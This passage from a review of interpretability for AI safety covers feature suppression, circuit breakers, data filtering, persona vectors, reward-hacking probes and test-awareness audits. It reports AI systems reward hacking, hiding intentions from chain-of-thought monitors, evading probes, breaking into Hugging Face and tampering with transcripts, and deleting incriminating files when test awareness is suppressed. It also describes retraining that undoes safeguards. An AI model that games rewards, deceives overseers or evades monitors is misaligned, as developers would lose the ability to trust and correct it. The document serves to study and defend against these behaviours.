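Muhamed and colleagues also tried choosing features without any hazardous texts. They searched public feature descriptions for "Biology" and took the 20 most relevant features. With a threshold chosen after trying several, this still did better than RMU and the earlier clamping method. Choosing the threshold this way makes the result somewhat optimistic, but it is one of the few cases where readable labels replaced a training set.

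When the researchers retrained the RMU model on the benchmark's own questions, its score rose quickly and eventually passed that of an untreated model given the same retraining. A model with the guardrails reapplied after retraining recovered more slowly. Reapplying them is useful for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. But the slower recovery doesn't show that the capability was deleted, because the guardrails were in place during the test and anyone with the weights could leave them out.

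Larger autoencoders may make clamping more precise. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four small models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the features most specific to one author at a time. They divided the damage to the model's predictions about that author by the damage to its predictions about the others. In Llama 3.2 1B, this ratio rose from 3.1 when the autoencoder had about 4,000 features to 6.1 when it had about 64,000. In GPT-2 Large it rose from 1.1 to 5.5, but in the smallest GPT-2 it fell slightly. No layer was consistently the best place to intervene. Hatua and colleagues warn against presenting such methods as certified deletion, since the effect lasts only while the autoencoder is part of the model.

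### Writing the suppression into the weights

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoder features to decide what to change in the model's weights, so the autoencoder does not have to run afterwards. It selected features that were active more often and more strongly on expert virology papers than on general biology papers. It then fine-tuned the model to suppress those features on the virology papers while keeping its activations on the general papers close to the original model's. Training on a few sentences of fluent text about the subject helped keep the model's writing coherent.

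For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were as follows. Here the scores cover all the test questions, including those the untreated model got wrong.

| | Hazardous biology | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU and preserved much more ordinary biology knowledge, but the model's fluency score on biology prompts still fell by over a third. When asked to continue a harmless sentence about how viruses replicate, the RMU-treated model produced a jumble of repeated words, while the CRISP-treated model continued sensibly. For cybersecurity, CRISP lowered the hazardous knowledge score from 41.0% to 29.4% and the MMLU score from 61.2% to 58.9%.

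In Gemma 2 2B, the selected features included one publicly labeled as relating to flowers and another as relating to financial crises. Inspection showed that the "flower" feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. A developer who chose features by label would have missed both. Suppressing them might also affect what the model writes about flowers or banks, and the benchmark scores would hardly show this.

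CRISP's changes are persistent, but they don't necessarily delete the knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues say that traces of it may remain and that whether the changed model can resist deliberate attempts to extract it is an open question.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that a harmful answer breaks down while the model is producing it. Jailbreaks take many forms, but all of them have to make the model generate harmful text, so training that disrupts the activations behind that process should also work against jailbreaks that nobody has seen yet.

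The method uses a set of harmful answers and a set of harmless conversations. A model that refuses well won't produce the relevant activations in response to a harmful request, so the researchers often removed the requests and kept only the answers. They then fine-tuned a small set of extra weights while comparing each new activation h′ with the original model's activation *h* on the same text:

loss on harmful text = a · ReLU(cos(h, h′))

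loss on harmless text = r · ‖h − h′‖

Here cos is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (0, 5) gives a cosine of 20/25 = 0.8, so training keeps pushing the activation away from the original direction. At (4, −3) the cosine is 0 and the pushing stops. The harmful content is then no longer represented along the direction that the later layers used. During training, *a* falls to half its starting value and *r* rises from zero to that same value, so the emphasis shifts from disrupting harmful text toward preserving everything else.

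In the next table, harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack.

| | Harmful compliance | MT-Bench | Average of general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
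| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3 |

Adversarial training means fine-tuning a model on known attacks. The adversarially trained Mistral also differed from the others in the rest of its fine-tuning, so not all of the gap in conversation quality is due to the defence. Still, the losses from circuit breakers are far smaller than those from clamping a refusal feature. One likely reason is that circuit-breaker training can adjust many weights and explicitly penalises changes to harmless activations, while a clamp applies the same intervention to every input.

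### Leaving dangerous material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining test on circuit breakers and on models trained without most of the dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, they filtered the documents by searching for terms related to biological threats. The strict filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version kept flagged documents in the final phase of training if a small classifier labeled them harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

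Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers. Since this text wasn't about biological threats, the knowledge must have still been in the model, and the circuit breakers had only blocked it. The same retraining didn't change the scores of models trained on filtered data. Those models resisted even when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with the other safeguards.

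Because filtering only removes material from the training data, the filtered models could still answer a hazardous question well when given a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breakers mostly failed even with the passage, so the two defences complement each other, though nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with such a passage. The weakness matters for agents that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the passage too. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from it, by giving only vetted scientists access to a database of the missing material.

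O'Brien and colleagues also found a problem with WMDP, the benchmark used for most of these results. A model can score 46% on its biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, without knowing any biology. Scores near 25% after unlearning may therefore partly reflect confusion about the questions rather than ignorance of the subject. Farrell and colleagues saw related behavior in an RMU model, which chose option A on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before unlearning.

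Filtering has to happen before training, so correcting a mistake or covering a new danger is expensive. It may also work better for some abilities than for others. Facts about a pathogen appear in a limited number of documents, but much of hacking is ordinary programming skill.

In October 2026, Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, announced that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its new open-weight model (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate, but it still scored far higher than the previous model, which scored 33%.

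*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot therefore probably left the hacking material out of only this later training, and the base model kept whatever it had already learned about hacking. If so, this is a much weaker form of filtering than training from scratch on filtered data, and it provides little evidence about how well training from scratch would work for hacking.

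### Could suppressing a scam feature weaken scam recognition?

A model may use the same feature to write scams and to recognise them, so suppressing that feature to stop users from scamming others could leave the users themselves less protected from scams. For example, if a developer clamps the feature to a low value at every token and the assistant then reads a scam email about an unpaid parcel fee, the later layers receive activations that represent the email as less like a scam. The assistant might then summarise the email, or even pay the fee, without warning the user.

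None of the steering and unlearning experiments described here tested this concern. Templeton and colleagues only amplified the scam feature. Two related results suggest that the concern is realistic. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed the code error feature, Claude 3 Sonnet overlooked a bug. In the experiments with passages, circuit breakers, which are meant to prevent harmful answers, also stopped models from using information in the text they were given.

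To reduce the risk, a developer could steer only while the model writes its reply, as Anthropic suggests, because steering the whole conversation also changes how the model processes the user's message. That would protect the model's first reading of the email, but the clamp could still interfere when the model writes "this is a scam". A developer could also look for a feature in the late layers, where Arad and colleagues found that features mostly affect the output. Either way, the developer would have to test scam writing and scam recognition separately, because measuring only the fall in successful scam writing could hide a fall in warnings.

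### Use in deployed models

It is unclear whether any deployed model uses feature suppression. The studies of clamping all describe experiments, and several advise against immediate use. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that steered models would need careful evaluation before deployment, and O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues wanted to understand the loss of ability better first. A company could have adopted the technique since then without announcing it. Moonshot deliberately reduced an ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a released model, but did so by changing the training data, which requires no knowledge of the model's features.

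## Using internal signals during training

Moonshot changed what its model could do by choosing different training data, and interpretability may help developers choose such data well. A developer could use activations or features to find examples that would teach a model bad habits, notice tasks that reward cheating, or keep an unwanted trait from forming. These methods change the next model rather than add safeguards to the current one, so nothing extra has to run after release. They mostly affect how a model tends to behave, and none of the methods studied below is meant to delete dangerous knowledge.

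### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set.

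OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) found that training a model on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every subject tested, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas, the original model starts with freelance work, while the copy trained on bad car advice starts with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on people to check training data, because people are more likely to miss subtle errors.

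To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They worked in three steps:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen.
2. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

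The feature ranked tenth in the first step had the strongest effect. On web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. On chat data, it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the copy trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal advice.

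Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to fit a dataset of bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Their reinforcement learning experiments, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well, support this explanation. Rewarding wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, even though a score contains far less information than a written example, so the model had probably already learned the character.

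### An early warning and a cheap repair

The rise in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison. A developer could also tell them apart by asking the models questions, so the results from partly bad datasets are more interesting. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong in health advice data, and when 75% of the examples were insecure in code data. But the feature had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

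This was an easy case for an early warning system because the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for and had questions that brought it out. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but somebody would have had to recognise them as a problem. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the harmful change was probably one of the largest, whereas a full training programme changes a model in many ways at once.

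Wang and colleagues repaired the copy trained on insecure code without using any features, by fine-tuning it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the misalignment score to almost zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 training steps of four examples each. However, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fallen back to their original level after 180 steps.

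*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced emergent misalignment more than steering did. So in these experiments, features were more useful for noticing and explaining the problem than for fixing it.

### Persona vectors

A developer who already knows which trait to avoid doesn't need to search millions of features. The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), and a description of it. An automated system writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then collects the model's activations while it answers. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

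v = mean activation when answers show the trait − mean activation when they don't

This is the difference-in-means method, which needs no autoencoder. The researchers tested it mainly on sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination (making up facts), in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Steering with each vector produced the corresponding trait.

The vectors can also predict what a dataset will teach. The team's own summary of *Persona vectors* calls the measure the projection difference. It compares each answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given by itself:

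projection difference = mean of (h_data − h_own) · v / ‖v‖

Suppose an answer in the dataset measures 3 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answer measures 1, the difference is 2, and training on the example will probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer already measures 3, the difference is zero, and training on the example will do little to increase its sycophancy.

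Anthropic tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the examples with the highest projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest usually showed less. The pattern persisted after a language model had removed every example that openly displayed the trait, so the vectors must have picked up something the filter missed. For instance, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination, though few people checking the data for fabricated facts would think to remove such answers.

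### Adding a trait to keep it out

Removing data is not always possible, since a flawed dataset may also teach something useful. Anthropic first tried fine-tuning on such data and then steering the finished model away from the unwanted trait. This suppressed the trait but made the model less capable. Preventative steering, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine, instead adds the trait's persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

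Adding a vector that pushes a model towards evil during training can reduce how much of that trait the weights learn, though the method seems perverse. Training changes the weights only as far as the examples require, so they don't have to change to produce a trait that the vector already supplies.

In a simplified example, one number measures the trait. The original model is at 1, and a model at 5 would fit the bad examples best.

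| Training data | Best fit | Added during training | Level the weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, no steering | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bad, weaker steering | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Bad, stronger steering | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless, stronger steering | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The last column also shows the trait's level after release, when the vector is no longer added. With stronger steering, the trait ends up at its original level. The last row predicts that steering during harmless training should push the trait *below* that level. Chen and Arditi (2025) observed this for sycophancy and hallucination in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, where both fell to about zero. In real training, the model can fit the examples in other ways, so the arithmetic is only a guide.

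Chen and Arditi also measured steering's side effects on a realistic task, teaching a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more, perhaps because, for the model, stating an unfamiliar truth is similar to inventing something. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its starting level, but accuracy on the new facts then fell to 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training. Preventative steering also left the MMLU score intact.

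### An outside audit

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three open models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. They repeated the training with preventative steering at various strengths and measured whether the models still refused harmful requests. The table compares no steering with the strongest setting. "Attack success" is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that succeeded.

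| Model and trait | Trait remaining with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

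The traits mostly persisted, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Refusals improved, but the steering may largely have undone damage that the hallucination data seems to have caused.

Side effects can also be harmful. For sycophancy in the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench didn't change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of tests, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed this increase. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes are unreliable, but this is hardly a concern for the drop from 91.2% to 6.3%.

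### Finding tasks that reward cheating

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so a developer can't inspect them all in advance. If the scoring has a loophole, training may reinforce reward hacking. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

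Goodfire's description of the behaviour includes recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem. A model can speculate about hidden tests and still write a correct program, so these high rates don't mean that most of the solutions were fraudulent.

To find an internal signal, Goodfire applied difference in means to simple synthetic code examples. It then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another was about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in a picture. The direction therefore represented a concept broader than the code examples.

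Goodfire also trained probes to detect reward hacking. It reports that the probes caught cases that monitors reading the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data. The text those monitors read may also be unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, and they also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

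Goodfire's title claims that models "know" when they are reward hacking. However, the passages about speed tests and image processing only describe cheating, much as some of the scam feature's texts only mention scams. This direction might also activate strongly when a model considers a shortcut and rejects it. Developers need to know how well the probes distinguish actual reward hacking from these cases, and the reported performance comes from Goodfire itself.

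A probe could be useful in training even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a probe detects 70% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, and the model attempts each task 200 times. On a sound task where 2% of attempts are hacks, the probe flags about 13 attempts. On a task with a loophole that 60% of attempts exploit, it flags about 88. The developer can then repair the second task, or remove it if it turns out to be impossible. Goodfire proposes using probes this way and also pausing a run when hacking appears. It is still researching how much such interventions reduce reward hacking.

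### Penalising what a probe detects

The developer can also lower the reward whenever a probe detects hacking. *Steering RL Training* describes a small test of this with Qwen 3 4B. The model had to solve programming problems, but its answer could overwrite the function that ran the tests. It almost never did so at first, but after 200 training steps with no intervention, it cheated successfully on about 79% of problems.

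The researchers then added a monitor and either penalised the attempts it flagged or left them out of training, which they call screening. They ran each version three times.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which attempts cheat | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Linear probe | 0% hacking | One run learned to cheat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the text | Some protection, but worse programming | Two runs learned to cheat |

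The probe was right about only 80% of attempts during the penalty runs. An artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse, with 15% hacking on average. The probe may have been responding to something that comes before a hack, in which case some of its apparent errors were useful. The experiment didn't test this guess.

The comparison with text monitors is less impressive than it looks because, to save money, the researchers used a small model without reasoning as the monitor and asked it only once about each attempt. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that simple checks of the output did as well as probes on a small task where correctness is easy to verify. If a program can check for the loophole directly, there is little reason to train a probe. Another approach, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the cheat is allowed,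 so that it doesn't learn cheating as a general habit. In *Steering RL Training*, this prevented hacking in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

### Could training teach a model to escape the detector?

If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe fires, training reinforces both good behaviour and misbehaviour that the probe doesn't detect, because the model can avoid the penalty either way. If the model learns to evade the probe, the misbehaviour continues and the probe can no longer reveal it. Critics therefore want to reserve interpretability for examining finished models, as the "test set for safety" that Anthropic hoped for in 2024.

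Something similar has happened with written reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that moderate training against a chain-of-thought monitor made agents more capable and better aligned. With too much, the agents hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. Activations may behave differently, but there is little evidence so far. In the runs of *Steering RL Training* where the model learned to cheat despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. There were too few runs to show whether the model had learned to evade it.

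In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Neel Nanda defends research on training with internal signals. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but never on its activations. Experiments are needed to find out whether a detector still works after a model is trained against it. If one probe stops working, a new probe or a different kind of tool may still work. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a test set, so developers may lose less by training on internals than critics suppose.

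One commenter replied that the order of the checks matters. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning for hidden problems, and then the activations. Once the developer also trains on the activations, nothing is left to check. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already proved that it causes concealment.

The objection is strongest against a penalty based on the only detector a developer has. Nanda worries most about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, since this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, a new one trained afterwards has a better chance of working. The objection is much weaker against choosing data with a persona vector, because the model in training didn't write that data and can't adapt it to avoid detection. Preventative steering involves no penalty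 for the model to evade, and it removes a reason to learn the trait. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* similarly accepts the objection to straightforward training against interpretability tools but defends research into other ways of using them in training.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let a model learn from the reward hacks a monitor detects, but confine the resulting changes to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This prevented reward hacking, including hacks the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

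A developer can reduce the risk by keeping at least one detector out of training, but this takes discipline. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic several times accidentally let training act on its models' written reasoning. A developer could make the same kind of mistake with a probe.

### What developers report using

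The clearest reported use of internal signals on a released model is to monitor training. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations, has a section on large-scale monitoring of reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, an independent summary of the card, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from training and checked features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. It then grouped the transcripts where these features were in the top 1% of their range and looked for worrying behaviour.

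In one training transcript, the model had instructions not to use macros (small automation scripts) but used them anyway. It also added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". A tool that translates activations into sentences produced descriptions of a marker meant to fool an automated checker, although the model had written nothing about being graded. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning influenced what the model did.

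OpenAI's internal activation classifiers also monitor models in training. In both cases, the developer describes watching for misbehaviour, not using the signal as a reward or penalty. OpenAI has proposed the toxic persona feature as part of an early warning system. The tests of persona vectors and preventative steering used small open models. Nanda would be very surprised if frontier developers trained on internal signals soon, because it would complicate expensive systems that already work. A commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

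## Checking a model for its own misconduct

When Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it looked for misconduct by the model rather than by its users. A model can break a rule and still produce acceptable work, or behave well in a safety test only because it has recognised the test. Internal signals offer a second source of evidence in both cases. OpenAI uses activation probes as a first filter on the activity of its internal agents, but most of the published detail comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models.

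### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation where it could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that such a situation looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved after doing so. This made its good scores hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that its low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

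A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a developer can't solve the problem just by ignoring the runs in which the model mentions one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* therefore includes an examination of the model's activations, which the company believed was the first such audit of a frontier model before release.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They compared the final model with an earlier version from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the misalignment tests, some of the features whose activity had increased most were about fake or suspicious content, fiction, and machine-generated text. For one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being in a test can't have caused the increase there.

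To find out whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed them by steering against them at every token. They tried 14 directions: ten features and four differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often in the main set of 100 prompts, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave.

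| Test | Unmodified model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, strongest effect of suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one invented scenario, the model is a company's assistant and has been leaking the company's techniques to students. It learns that a scan may expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance period without leaving a record. The unmodified model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed one of the test-related directions, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the unmodified model refused partly because it recognized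 the test without saying so.

Strong steering can also damage a model's reasoning, and the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features by the same amount as the test-related ones. This never caused a misaligned action, so the effect doesn't come only from disturbing the model. The control is less informative about the four directions made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not match the size of those directions to that of the features.

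### What the result implies about the test scores

On the invented temptations, the strongest suppression of test awareness brought Sonnet 4.5 most of the way back to Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct, so test awareness might account for much of the apparent improvement on that set. It accounts for little of the improvement on research sabotage, where suppression reversed only a few of more than 40 percentage points. Suppression had no measured effect on financial crimes. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains only part of the model's better scores on certain tests.

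The comparison is slightly unfair to Sonnet 4.5, because it was the only model whose recognition of tests was suppressed. Anthropic expects other Claude models also behave somewhat better when they recognise a test, in which case Sonnet 4's score may overstate how well it behaves.

Neither 0% nor 8–9% is a good estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in a real situation of this kind. The 0% figure comes from runs in which the model usually recognised the test. The 8–9% figure is the largest effect among 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the strengths to produce visible effects. It also comes from a state the model would not normally enter.

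In longer tests, an automated auditor talked to Sonnet 4.5 over many turns. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to train a system on user data marked "do not use", even though it acknowledged that this broke the rules. In another scenario, it kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning nearby villagers. The steered model generally went along with harmful instructions or leading situations instead of pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test merely brings ethical principles to the model's attention. It found no deception or secrecy features among those that had grown during training, though it does not treat this as proof.

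There were also signs of real improvement. Features for sinister, mystical-sounding AI characters weakened during training, whereas the persona features in OpenAI's fine-tuned models had strengthened. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argues that test awareness is not the main explanation for the improvement, because the model also did better in parts of the evaluation where it lacked the context to tell a test from real use.

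The features poorly predicted what a model would do without steering. Anthropic ran an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 prompts. In the runs where the model did not mention a test, the features separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so a developer could not use them to pick out the runs that went wrong.

The examination changed how Anthropic described its results, but the company still released Sonnet 4.5. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of a similar set of tests. Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was being tested, and the company expected that it had recognised the other tests too.

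### Turning an activation into words

The suppression experiments required researchers to decide which directions might represent a test. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no such guess. It trains one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

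1. The model under study reads a text, and researchers record its activation *h* at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads the description without seeing *h* or the original text, and produces a list of numbers, ĥ.
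4. Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ closer to *h*.

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² averaged over many activations, the same reconstruction error as for a sparse autoencoder. The reconstructor learns from this error directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The verbalizer initially writes nonsense because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts.

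They measure success by the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average error is 0.15, the description preserves 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variation. The preparation alone gives about 30–40%, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

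The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions at one token to describe a penalty for even numbers, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers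 much more often than steering it in a random direction did. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the experiment does not seem to work on the public version of the model.

### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while examining Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

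In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its instructions were to report tool results accurately, so this could look like deliberate deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that instead of the tool. References to deception appeared only when it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of how features influenced the answer also found that the model's earlier result had more influence than the tool's.

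The most important use was to look for signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to use this information, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one of the descriptions read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

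To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as "aware" if at least one token's description referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for a well-known programming benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on the company's website.

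These percentages don't show how strongly the model suspected a test. With 50 descriptions per response, an error rate of 0.1% per description would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. Sampling can also miss awareness, and in the blackmail test the measure found less of it than the model had expressed in writing. The differences between conditions are better evidence. Awareness fell when the researchers steered against it, and tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

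Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might prompt it to notice clues it had overlooked, and a deceptive model might lie. Probes would avoid both problems and use much less compute.

### Invented details

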